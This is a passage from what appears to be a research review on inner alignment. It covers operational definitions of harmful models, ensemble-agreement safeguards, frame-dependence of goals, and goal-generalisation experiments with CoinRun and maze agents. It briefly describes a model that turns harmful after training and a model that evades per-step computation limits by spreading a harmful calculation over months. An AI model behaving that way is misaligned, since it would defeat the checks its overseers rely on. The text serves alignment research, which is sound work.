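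Demski suggests several operational definitions, one of which is plain error on new data. This ignores everything specific to inner alignment, but a sufficiently strong bound on such errors would rule out a model that turns harmful after training, so the definition is tight. However, a very low error rate still permits one error at a critical moment, so he also suggests weighting errors by their importance. He is less sure about two other definitions, significant inference during deployment and explicit representation of goals, because a harmful model might have neither. For example, a limit on computation per step would not stop a model that spread a harmful calculation over months.

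O can also include too much. If it contains every model that has any objective, and indicator objectives count, then it contains every deterministic model, and proving that such a model belongs to O is trivial. The regret bound of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids including too much or too little, within its limits. It covers every way of losing reward, whatever the model's goal, but does not cover situations outside the space of levels or mistakes in the reward itself.

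Demski also discusses a method that acts only when, say, 100 separately trained models agree, and otherwise asks for feedback. If at least one of them is always right and harmless, no harmful model can control the output. The guarantee therefore depends on which models are in the set. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from training runs with different random seeds, so 100 CoinRun agents might well all run past the coin.

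### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Each of these arguments requires someone to choose a set of objectives, and two papers from 2025 conclude that goals are therefore relative to an observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent can be judged only relative to a "reference frame". A frame specifies the system's boundary, which variables can count as causes of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Without a principle for which goals are meaningful, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock may have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary. They describe their case as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

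Rajcic and Søgaard object to behavioural measures, and they argue that looking inside a system does not help either. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that the same goal can take so many internal forms that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the weights fully determine what each network does, and running a network on examples of both tasks would presumably show which one it had learned. Their other argument, that what makes something a system's goal can lie partly outside the system, is harder to dismiss. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while representing only something yellow.

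An observer must choose, but some choices are better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that an observer might select frames by their power to predict or explain, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their users state the assumptions. The predictions must be about new conditions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their own score, which measures prediction under familiar conditions, can differ greatly between two almost identical policies if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

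CoinRun's permeable wall separated two objectives that had predicted the same behaviour until then, "reach the wall" and "go right". The agent's behaviour contradicted "reach the wall" all 114 times. A constant reward predicts no particular behaviour in any level, and an indicator reward that lists the agent's actions in the old levels predicts none in the new ones.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes, some of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent every possible choice between two of 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs. Their set of objectives gives each object a single score, and an agent's probability of choosing A over B is

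$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, the formula implies that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Training had not required this consistency, since each agent had only ever had to reach one object at a time.

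They also predicted preferences from training histories, using a model with 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, some of them trained with distracting objects. In the model, an object's value is the sum of values for its shape and colour, and training raises the values of the features it rewards. When they fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two in succession. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The right weights for an objective's features may therefore differ between training set-ups.

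This answers the charge of arbitrariness only for simple mazes and one type of network. A test of prediction can compare only the sets of objectives that someone has proposed, and it cannot separate two sets that make the same predictions in every available test. The researchers could tell two goals apart in the wall experiment because they had thought of both and could build a level in which the goals led to different behaviour.
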